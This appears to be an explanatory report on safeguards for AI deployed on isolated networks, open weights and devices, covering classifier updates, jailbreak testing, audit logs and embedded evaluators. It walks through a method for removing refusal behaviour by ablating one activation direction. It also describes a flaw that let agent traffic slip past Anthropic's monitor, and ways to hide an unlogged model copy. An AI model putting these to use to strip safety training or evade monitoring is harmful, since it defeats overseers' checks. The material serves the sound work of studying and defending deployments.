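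When a model ranks a list of targets, the prompt and answer would be the same whether an officer then studied the list for an hour or a script sent the first item to a drone within a second. Timestamps in the system that receives the list could reveal the difference, but that system belongs to the military.

Most real prompts contain some clues, so a classifier would do better than chance. But forbidden requests are probably rare, which makes even a good classifier's alerts hard to use. Suppose 100 of 100,000 analysis requests in a month break the rule. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce 90 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones. Someone would have to trace where the data came from in all 2,088 flagged requests to find the 90, and would still miss the other 10.

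OpenAI argues that no single safeguard has to work alone, because the classifiers, cleared staff, cloud-only rule and contract reinforce one another. It published this argument in response to Anthropic's public statement, several days before the memo became public, so the argument is not a direct reply to Amodei's objection.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent safeguards each caught half of all violations, only one violation in eight would get past all of them. But if staff investigate only what the classifier flags, and OpenAI ends the contract only after staff find a violation, then any violation the classifier misses gets past all three. Half of the violations would go unnoticed, the same as with the classifier alone.

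The cleared staff are therefore the most important part of OpenAI's answer, if they can find out things the classifier cannot detect. An engineer working with a military unit may know that the unit's data comes from a broker, or that nobody reads the target lists. Their usefulness depends on where the engineers work, what they may ask and whether they can report a concern to someone who can act on it. OpenAI's announcement does not settle any of these points.

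The cloud-only rule also limits autonomous weapons less than OpenAI claims. OpenAI argues that such weapons need a model on board, which is plausible for a drone that must steer towards a target after losing its connection. But a model in a data centre could choose the targets and send them to drones running simpler software. Choosing targets this way would not require edge deployment, though the contract might still forbid this use.

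For all three companies, the public has to rely on statements that it cannot test.

| Claim | Who could confirm it | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot view prompts or alter a deployed Claude model | The military and its cloud providers | Sworn statements that the government did not rebut |
| OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers on the classified network | The military, the cloud operator and OpenAI's cleared staff | OpenAI's announcement |
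| Nobody has crossed OpenAI's red lines | Someone with the prompts, the origin of the data and the records of later decisions | OpenAI's confidence that it would know |
| Google adjusts its filters when the government asks | Google and the military | Press reports |

The first claim has the best support, because a party with opposing interests had the chance to disprove it. The third claim is the hardest to confirm, even for people with clearance, since the necessary records may belong to several agencies.

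### Commercial products for isolated networks

Banks, hospitals and government agencies outside the military can also buy models that run without an internet connection. Google has offered Gemini on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud since August 2025. The customer installs the servers and software in its own building, and they never have to connect to Google. Google, another company or the customer runs the equipment, depending on the contract.

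In this arrangement, the customer physically holds the machines and the data. Google does not publish Gemini's weights and does not want customers to copy them, so it uses secure enclaves to protect the model in memory. The customer can send prompts to Gemini but cannot open the model file, retrain the model or remove its safety training without breaking the hardware protection. The earlier warning about physical attacks applies here because the customer has sole physical access to the servers.

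Filters outside the weights are easier to change. The product's design determines which ones an administrator can switch off. A supplier might lock a filter so that the model will not run without it, or might let the customer choose the filter's settings. Once the product is on an isolated network, the supplier cannot see which settings the customer chose or whether the customer has installed the latest version, which someone has to bring in physically.

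Suppose the financial firm from earlier moves its investment assistant to such a product. The firm now holds every record the assistant creates, including prompts, answers, tool calls and administrators' changes to the settings. If an employee uses the assistant to steer clients towards a fraudulent fund, the firm can investigate more thoroughly than Google could have. But if the firm's managers ordered the fraud, no outside company would have a copy of the evidence. In a connected cloud, a provider that kept records might have flagged the account.

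### Downloaded weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out its classifiers and ignore the usage policy in its licence. The developer of an open-weight model often does not know who has accepted its terms, whereas Anthropic at least knew which customer had accepted its own.

Removing safety training takes a little work. Fine-tuning can do it, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that requires no training.

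1. The user runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each token.
2. Subtracting the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones gives a direction in which the two sets differ. The user scales it to length one and calls it *r*.
3. While the model runs, the user replaces each list of numbers *x* with *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*, which removes the part of *x* that points along *r*.

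If *x* and *r* had only two numbers each, *x* might be (3, 4) and *r* might be (1, 0). The calculation turns *x* into (0, 4), setting the first number to zero and keeping the second. Real models use thousands of numbers, and removing one direction leaves most of their abilities intact. The method sharply reduced refusals in all 13 open chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, which had up to 72 billion weights. The user can also make the change permanent by editing the weights file.

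An outside party who obtains a model file can compare its hash with the original's. A mismatch proves that the file has changed, but not why. Quantizing the model or fine-tuning it to write better medical notes would also change the hash. To find out whether the safety training has survived, the outside party has to test the model on requests it should refuse. Nobody outside can run these tests if the user keeps the model on a private machine.

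Software for running open models can usually save prompts and answers, but the user decides whether and where to save them and when to delete them. A company may keep good logs to find its own mistakes, but someone using a model to plan a crime has no reason to keep any, and the model's developer has no copy of the prompts or answers.

Developers can still test their own copy of a model for dangerous abilities, which shows what the model could do in anyone's hands. They should test it with the safeguards removed, because some users will remove them, and they must do so before release, because they cannot recall the file afterwards.

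### Phones, vehicles and drones

A model on an edge device must fit in much less memory than a data centre offers. A model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes. A separate classifier of the same size would double that, so a manufacturer has a reason to use a smaller classifier or none. On such devices, more of the protection is likely to come from safety training and limits on what the model can control.

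Who can remove these safeguards depends on the device. A phone maker can block software it has not signed, which stops most owners from altering a built-in model. But the owner can often install a separate open-weight model as an ordinary app, with whatever safeguards the app's maker chose. The military controls the software on its own drones, but an enemy who captures one may be able to extract the model, including everything the manufacturer put in the weights.

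Text is easy to store, since 100,000 requests at about 10 kilobytes each fit into a gigabyte. Sensor data takes far more space. Video at 5 megabits a second, for example, fills about 2.25 gigabytes an hour. If a drone records the model's decision but discards the video, an investigator can see that the model classified a vehicle as hostile but can't check whether it was right.

Collecting the records is the larger difficulty. A phone can upload its logs when it next connects, if its owner has agreed. A drone's logs may be lost when it crashes, and investigators would most want to examine those flights. If devices that misbehave are more likely to be lost, the surviving logs will make the whole fleet look safer than it is.

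### Making local logs harder to rewrite

An operator who holds the only copy of a log can edit it before showing it to an auditor. A hash chain makes this harder, and it works on a machine with no network connection. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so altering entry 500 changes its hash and every later one.

The operator could still change an entry and recalculate the whole chain. To make this detectable, the operator can give the auditor the latest hash at regular intervals. A typical hash is 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the prompts, so someone could carry it out of a classified site on a slip of paper, if the security rules allow. An auditor who later gets access to the log can recompute the chain and compare it with the hashes received earlier. A match shows that nobody has changed the entries covered by that hash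 since the auditor received it.

The auditor still cannot tell whether the operator logged every request. The operator can run a second copy of the model without a log, and the chain for the first copy will remain intact. The operator can also rewrite entries made since the last slip, which could be up to a week's worth with weekly slips or a year's worth with yearly ones.

### What the EU requires deployers to record

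A customer is much more likely to keep logs if the law requires it. The EU's AI Act requires deployers, its term for organisations that use an AI system in their work, to keep logs for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or judge whether a person can repay a loan.

The Act requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, to build the system so that it records events automatically. The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The deployer must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and cooperate with the authorities.

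The phrase about control makes the duty heavier for on-premises systems. When a bank uses a credit-scoring system in a provider's cloud, the provider may control some of the logs and has its own duty to keep those. When the bank runs the same system on its own isolated servers, it controls all the logs, and the air gap does not exempt it from keeping them. Six months of logs would let an annual auditor examine about half the year, compared with about 8% under cloud customers' 30-day arrangements.

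The Act is less specific about what the logs must contain. They must help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but for most high-risk systems the Act does not expressly require complete prompts and answers. It sets a detailed minimum for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The last item records whether a human was in the loop, which Amodei said a classifier could not detect.

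Many systems fall outside these duties. An assistant that moves a client's savings into a new fund is probably not high-risk under the Act, although financial rules may require the firm to keep records of the trade. A person who runs a downloaded model for private purposes is not a deployer. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require logging for a European army's equivalent of Claude Gov.

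The duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, whether a European employer keeps six months of logs from a hiring system on its own servers depends on other laws, its contracts and its own judgement.

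## How often safety classifiers need updating

An unchanged safety classifier becomes less effective over time because attackers find ways past it and users start asking for different things. A developer that runs its own service can replace the classifier for every customer at once. On an air-gapped network, the old classifier stays in use until someone carries in a new one, tests it and switches it on. How much that delay matters depends on how quickly classifiers lose effectiveness and how quickly developers can fix them.

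### From written rules to a working classifier

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written list of what to block and what to allow, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method, and Anthropic still used a version of it for Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

1. Staff write the constitution. For chemistry, it might forbid instructions for making a nerve agent and allow questions about storing bleach.
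2. A language model writes a large number of example conversations on both sides of the line.
3. Developers train a smaller model on these examples until it gives high scores to forbidden conversations and low scores to allowed ones.
4. They choose a threshold, which is the score above which the system blocks an exchange.
5. In use, the classifier scores the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

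A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) mostly chose thresholds that would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of requests to ChatGPT. To do this with 10,000 such conversations, a developer would sort them by score and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score.

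This calculation involves no attacks, so the developer has to measure separately how many attacks the classifier catches at that setting. OpenAI tested its monitors on deliberately hard cases before launching GPT-5.6. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, so even a new classifier can miss about one hard case in five.

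### Why a classifier ages

New attacks are the most obvious reason classifiers need updating. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the US and British governments found weaknesses in the company's classifiers both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them, but one attack exposed a weakness so general that the company restructured its safeguards.

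Changes in ordinary use also affect how often a classifier wrongly blocks requests. Suppose the financial firm's classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests. The firm then opens an insurance office whose staff ask about poisonings and injuries, and the classifier wrongly blocks 2% of their requests. If the new office sends a tenth of all requests, the firm's overall rate nearly triples, to 0.29%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Block rates have also differed between sets of real traffic. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to block 0.1% of WildChat blocked 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

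A new version of the guarded model can also make a classifier obsolete. Some classifiers read the model's internal activity instead of its text, and OpenAI trains and tunes these separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ between models. Models change often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had added GPT-6 Sol and Luna by 22 September, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October updates to both Sol and Luna. Classifiers that read only text are less closely tied to one model, but a more capable model may write things that an older classifier does not interpret correctly.

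Developers sometimes change how they handle a type of request, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development work. Willison quotes the company's notice that it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, starting the week of the launch. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers.

False alarms can be reason enough to update a classifier, even if nobody has broken it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it preferred a crude classifier to a delay of weeks or months. It then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The resulting August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

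### What testers found in successive versions

The 2025 design used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The 2026 production system evaluates each answer together with its prompt. A linear probe, a formula that takes very little compute, screens every exchange using the guarded model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The two scores together determine whether the system blocks the exchange.

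Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four versions. The testers looked for a single method for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Test prompts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million prompts |
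|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production system with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the old rate, testers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 prompts, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the payments and questions changed partway through.

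Four of the 13 weaknesses in the 2025 design applied to all eight questions, and testers reported that each took an average of 27 hours to find. Nobody found a weakness that applied to all eight in the production system during about 1,736 hours of testing. Experts working outside the paid programme found one in the two-classifier version, using automated tools and substantial effort, though nobody in the programme did.

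The newer production system also needs only 3.5% of the computing power that the 2025 design did, which matters to a customer who has to run the classifier on its own servers. It refused 0.05% of real requests in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, compared with the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025. Most of that drop probably came from things other than the new architecture, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073%.

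### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The time this took has varied greatly.

| Safeguards | Time AISI needed |
|---|---|
| Biology, a leading model from 2024–2025 | 10 minutes |
| Biology, another leading model released six months later | Over 7 hours |
| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 (2026) | 6 hours |
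| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 (2026) | Often within hours, in every round |

The tester broke the earlier model in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, but needed a new method for the later one. These two results show progress in biology, where companies have invested most, but not that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, the head of AISI's attack team said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

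The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. A criminal without that access would probably need longer, but a popular service has many attackers and only one has to succeed.

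Account bans can make an attacker's task harder. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that by the end of several months of testing, UK AISI could develop a universal attack on the biology safeguards only by triggering many alerts. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but in normal use it would probably have noticed the alerts and closed the account before the attack was ready. On an isolated network, the same classifier gives much less protection if nobody reads the alerts, because an insider can keep trying.

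### Retraining from a single example

If attackers eventually break every classifier, a developer can try to repair each one quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a classifier can learn from one successful attack.

Researchers put a small open classifier in front of three language models and attacked the combination with six known methods. For each method, they took one attack that had worked and used another language model to write 1,000 variations of it. They then retrained the classifier on the variations together with ordinary requests, adjusting its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Finally, they attacked again with the same methods and with altered versions that the classifier had not seen.

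The retrained classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks using the same methods and by 93.6% for those using altered ones. Of every 1,000 attacks of each type that would have worked before, about four using the same methods and 64 using altered ones would still get through. Retraining on repeated copies of the single example left an average success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% when retraining used all the variations.

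The models are now old and the six methods were public, so these percentages may not apply to current systems. The experiment also assumed that someone can recognise a successful attack afterwards, which requires records and a reviewer. Peng and colleagues say that quick repairs suit misuse that depends on prolonged access to a system whose safeguards have failed. A repair the next day is too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

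### How quickly developers have made repairs

Developers publish few repair times, and the shortest are for ordinary software flaws, not classifiers. The table lists these times alongside the main changes to Fable 5's safeguards.

| Change | Reason | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security flaws found by US government testers | Within one business day of the report |
| An OpenAI agent product, 2026 | Security flaw found by the company Zenity | Four days, from 4 to 8 June |
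| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, 2026 | Amazon researchers found a way past it | 18 days from the government's order to the announcement |
| Fable 5's biology classifier, 2026 | Too many false alarms | 59 days after launch |

The Zenity dates come from SecurityWeek. Fixing a flaw like that may mean changing a few lines of code. Retraining a classifier will usually take longer, because it requires new data and tests of whether the classifier blocks too much.

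The cybersecurity case is the best-documented classifier repair. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the Amazon researchers' report. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic considered the method minor because several weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the method in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Access returned on 1 July.

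The 18 days do not fully measure how long users could have exploited the weakness, because Anthropic did not say when the researchers found it and only a few approved organisations could use either model during most of the repair. That suspension was possible only because customers reached Fable 5 through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If a customer had run a copy on its own isolated machines, Anthropic could only have asked the customer to stop using it.

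Developers can repair safeguards much more often while a system is under test. From May to August 2025, OpenAI and AISI met roughly once a week as AISI reported problems and OpenAI changed the safeguards. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain classifiers and others to change product settings or enforcement. This shows that a developer can work at that pace with the help of a dedicated team of attackers, but not that a finished classifier needs a new version every week.

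### The exposure window

The exposure window runs from the first use of a new attack until a corrected safeguard is in place. It is the sum of three periods:

exposure window = time to notice + time to fix + time to install

The numbers below are invented. They are for a developer that takes two days to notice an attack and one more day to correct the classifier.

| Situation | Notice | Fix | Install | Exposure window |
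|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected service | 2 days | 1 day | 0 days | 3 days |
| Air-gapped network, attack also seen elsewhere | 2 days | 1 day | 30 days | 33 days |
| Air-gapped network, attack seen only inside, logs never leave | Never | – | – | No end |

In the middle row, someone uses the attack on a connected copy, the developer sees it there, and the correction eventually reaches both that copy and the isolated network. If updates arrive once a month, the wait for the next delivery is at most 30 days and averages about 15, plus any time for testing and approval.

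The air gap matters less when the fix is slow. If a fix took 18 days, as it did for Fable 5, the connected service would be exposed for 20 days and the isolated network for 50, or two and a half times as long. In the table, the isolated network is exposed for 11 times as long.

The problem in the last row is the most serious because faster deliveries do not fix it. The developer can't correct a weakness it never hears about, and may keep sending updates that leave it open. If its security rules allow, an operator could solve this by describing the attack to the developer without the surrounding secret material.

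The results of Peng and colleagues suggest that an operator could also make the repair itself, retraining a text classifier inside the network with one recorded attack, a language model to write variations and some spare chips. No log would have to leave the network, but someone inside would still have to notice the attack, and the developer would no longer know which classifier was running. An operator could use the same tools to weaken the classifier.

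A connected service can have a long window too. If alerts go only to the customer, as in some arrangements for business users, how soon anyone notices depends on the customer's staff. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers cannot patch weaknesses in open-weight models that other people host, so the window may never close for some users.

Published repair times mainly cover the middle term of the sum. When a friendly researcher reports an attack, the developer knows when the report arrived but not whether a criminal had already been using the same method for months. The two days in the example are therefore its least certain part.

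### Carrying an update across an air gap

The procedure differs between sites, but a careful one might go like this.

1. The developer packs the new classifier with its threshold, a list of changes and a set of test prompts with expected results. It adds a digital signature so that the operator can detect tampering.
2. Staff download the package to a connected machine, check the signature and scan the files for malware.
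3. They copy it to a disk and carry it in, or send it through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction.
4. Inside, they install it on a test machine and run the developer's prompts, along with ordinary requests from the site's own work. The ordinary requests show whether the new version would block too much.
5. A responsible official approves the change. Staff then switch the live system over, record the new file's hash and keep the old version in case they have to go back.

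Copying the update may take minutes. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the next delivery, the tests and the signature of the person in charge. Those steps also give the operator some protection against an update that interrupts important work, the fear behind the dispute over Claude on military networks, because an operator who tests each version first can at least choose when to take that risk.

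Staff can usually replace a text classifier without changing the model's weights, so the site doesn't have to retest the model's capabilities. A classifier with 4 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up a manageable 8 gigabytes. A linear probe is far smaller. For a 27-billion-weight open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe needs about 190,000 numbers, or less than half a megabyte.

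The probe works only with the model it was trained on. If the site installs a new model and keeps the old probe, the scores may be meaningless. If the site keeps an old model after the developer has switched to a newer one, it will stop getting probe updates unless the developer keeps making probes for the old model.

Antivirus software is a useful comparison because isolated networks have needed fresh virus definitions for decades. The US Defense Department's configuration guide for Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, treats definitions as out of date after seven days. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls calls for organisations to update their malware protection as new releases appear, under their own rules for managing changes, but sets no number of days. A site that had to meet the seven-day limit but received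 files once a month would be in breach for about three weeks each month.

The seven-day limit suggests that weekly deliveries to a secure network are a reasonable requirement, but it is weak evidence that safety classifiers need them. Antivirus companies publish new definitions at least daily, so a month-old file is missing dozens of releases. Anthropic announced two retrained classifiers for Fable 5 in the model's first two months, so a month-old copy would usually have been missing one at most. New virus definitions also mostly add to the old ones, while retraining a classifier can change how it classifies any request, so classifier updates are riskier to install untested.

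### What each update does to the last audit

An auditor who tested the old classifier doesn't know how well the new one works. If only the classifier has changed, some of the audit's findings still apply.

| Part of the audit | After a classifier update |
|---|---|
| What the model can do with safeguards off | Still valid, because the weights are the same |
| How many innocent requests the system blocks | Out of date, but a program can repeat the test |
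| How many known attacks it stops | Out of date, but a program can repeat the test |
| How well it resists attacks nobody has tried | Out of date, and people have to test it again |

Repeating the last part, the 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's production system, would take ten people about a month of full-time work. If the developer updated the classifier every month, the testers would not finish with one version before the next was released.

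After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. AISI could not verify how well the final version held up because the version it received had a configuration problem, according to The Decoder. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks AISI had reported by launch, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar attacks.

Developers can rerun old attacks against each new version, which software engineers call regression testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes doing this alongside new automated attacks. It is a sensible minimum, but it favours the newest system. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cybersecurity attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI says in its system card that older models do badly on its fixed collection of attacks partly because the attacks were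 designed to break them; an attacker who studies Astra will write different ones.

The same caution applies to repairs. OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after further work. Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifier stopped the reported method over 99% of the time. Each figure covers one attack, so it doesn't measure the chance that the next attack will work.

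An update that makes a classifier more permissive deserves at least as much attention as one that blocks something the classifier had missed. When Anthropic announced the new biology classifier in August, it gave a figure for the drop in fallbacks. It also said it had verified that the classifier still generally blocks harmful requests and sensitive research, but gave no figure for that. An auditor would need both figures to tell whether the classifier had become more accurate or just less strict.

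Slow updates keep audit results accurate for longer. If an isolated site keeps the same classifier for six months, the results describe the installed system throughout that time, and attestation or a file hash can help confirm that nobody has replaced the classifier. However, known attacks may also keep working until the next update.

### A fixed schedule or updates after events

None of the evidence from these developers and testers supports a fixed interval, such as 30 or 90 days. They describe updating classifiers after someone reports an attack, a new model arrives, the rules change or users complain about false alarms. Fable 5's two retrained classifiers came 22 and 59 days after launch, and each had its own cause. Two updates are too few to establish a rate, and developers may make smaller changes without announcing them.

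The right interval probably also depends on how hard people are trying to break the system. Suppose it takes about 1,700 hours of effort to find one serious weakness, as it did in the test of Anthropic's production system. If 100 people each spend ten hours a week attacking a public service, they will find one about every 12 days. Five dissatisfied employees who each spend two hours a week on an isolated copy would need more than three years. The 1,700-hour figure rests on a single discovery, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. The employees could also read about an attack outside work and try it the next day.

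A connected developer can respond to each event as it happens. Anthropic has proposed ranking attacks by how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into real harm and how easy they are to find. It promises to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

An isolated site may not hear about the event, so it has a better reason to keep a schedule. Monthly deliveries would limit how long the site waits for existing corrections, although no study shows that classifiers degrade after a month. The site could also agree on an emergency delivery for the most severe attacks, with the tests and the approving official chosen in advance, so that nobody has to work out the procedure while the old classifier is still running.

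## What auditors gain from working on the premises

An auditor inside an isolated site can look up which classifier is running there and ask the official who approved it what the tests involved, while an auditor outside would have only the operator's account. In 2026 independent evaluators began working inside the offices of AI developers. Far less is publicly known about how evaluators could work inside a government or business that runs the model itself.

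### What records and staff can reveal

Suppose a financial firm's written policy requires an adviser to approve every transfer that the firm's AI assistant proposes. A remote test can show whether the assistant asks for approval when an auditor types a request. In the firm's offices, the auditor can also see whether people follow the policy.

| Source | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|
| Configuration files | Someone turned off approval for transfers under $5,000 in March and never turned it back on |
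| Incident records | Two clients complained about transfers, and the firm closed both cases as user error |
| Internal test results | The firm's testers measured a 3% failure rate, but left it out of their summary for managers |
| Approval times | Advisers approved half of the transfers within two seconds |
| Interviews | Advisers approve without reading because they have too many requests to get through |

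A remote tester might have stumbled on the first problem, but not on the others.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw this work uncovered. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored. In October it reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

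Auditors on the premises can also follow a model through its training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late for some risks, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. A warning sign can also disappear before training ends if the model stops writing down the reasoning that revealed it. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. An auditor with access to only the final version could not have seen that rise.

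Companies can be more candid in internal documents than in published ones. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also concludes that they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

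### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their computers and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's published risk analysis, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

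OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity. Between them, they plan to examine alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developer intended), safeguards and monitoring.

Apollo Research will look for models that try to undermine alignment or controls, whether their own or their successors'. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

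The fullest public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, a large number of transcripts, and the unedited reasoning of some models. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part. Transluce controls what its report concludes, subject to redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like".

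| Evaluator and host | People | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | 3 weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | A small team | 6 days on site | Records of an incident, but not the model involved |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
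| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | 6 | Ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Not published | 6 weeks | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents |

The figures for the eleven-week stay come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

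Critics consider OpenAI's programme much narrower than what Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but writes that the programme does not meet that commitment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

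OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These are fair reasons for starting small, but approved contacts remain a problem because even an employee who wants to report something embarrassing is unlikely to do so while the company is listening.

### How much confidence an audit supports

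An auditor who has read the incident files has reason to be more confident in their conclusions than one who has read only a summary. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit relies on the company's word. The access they recommend increases with the level and the audit's scope, and can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

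| Level | What the auditor has to go on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, enough to judge a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, enough to judge risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
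| AAL-3 | Evidence on the full range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out deception that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible |

By this description, METR's recent work at Anthropic is probably moving towards AAL-2. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1 because OpenAI selects much of the evidence.

The highest level is hard to reach because a dishonest operator could run a second, unrecorded copy of a model. An auditor on the premises can at least look for one. Suppose the logs record enough work for ten chips, but electricity use suggests that sixteen are running. The operator then has to explain the other six. They may be doing something harmless, such as testing a new classifier, and the auditor can check. This works only if the operator tracks its computing power carefully. METR assessed several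 developers and found that they vary in how thoroughly they do this.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An embedded auditor has an advantage here because they can learn of a new classifier or a changed permission within days.

### Legal routes to access

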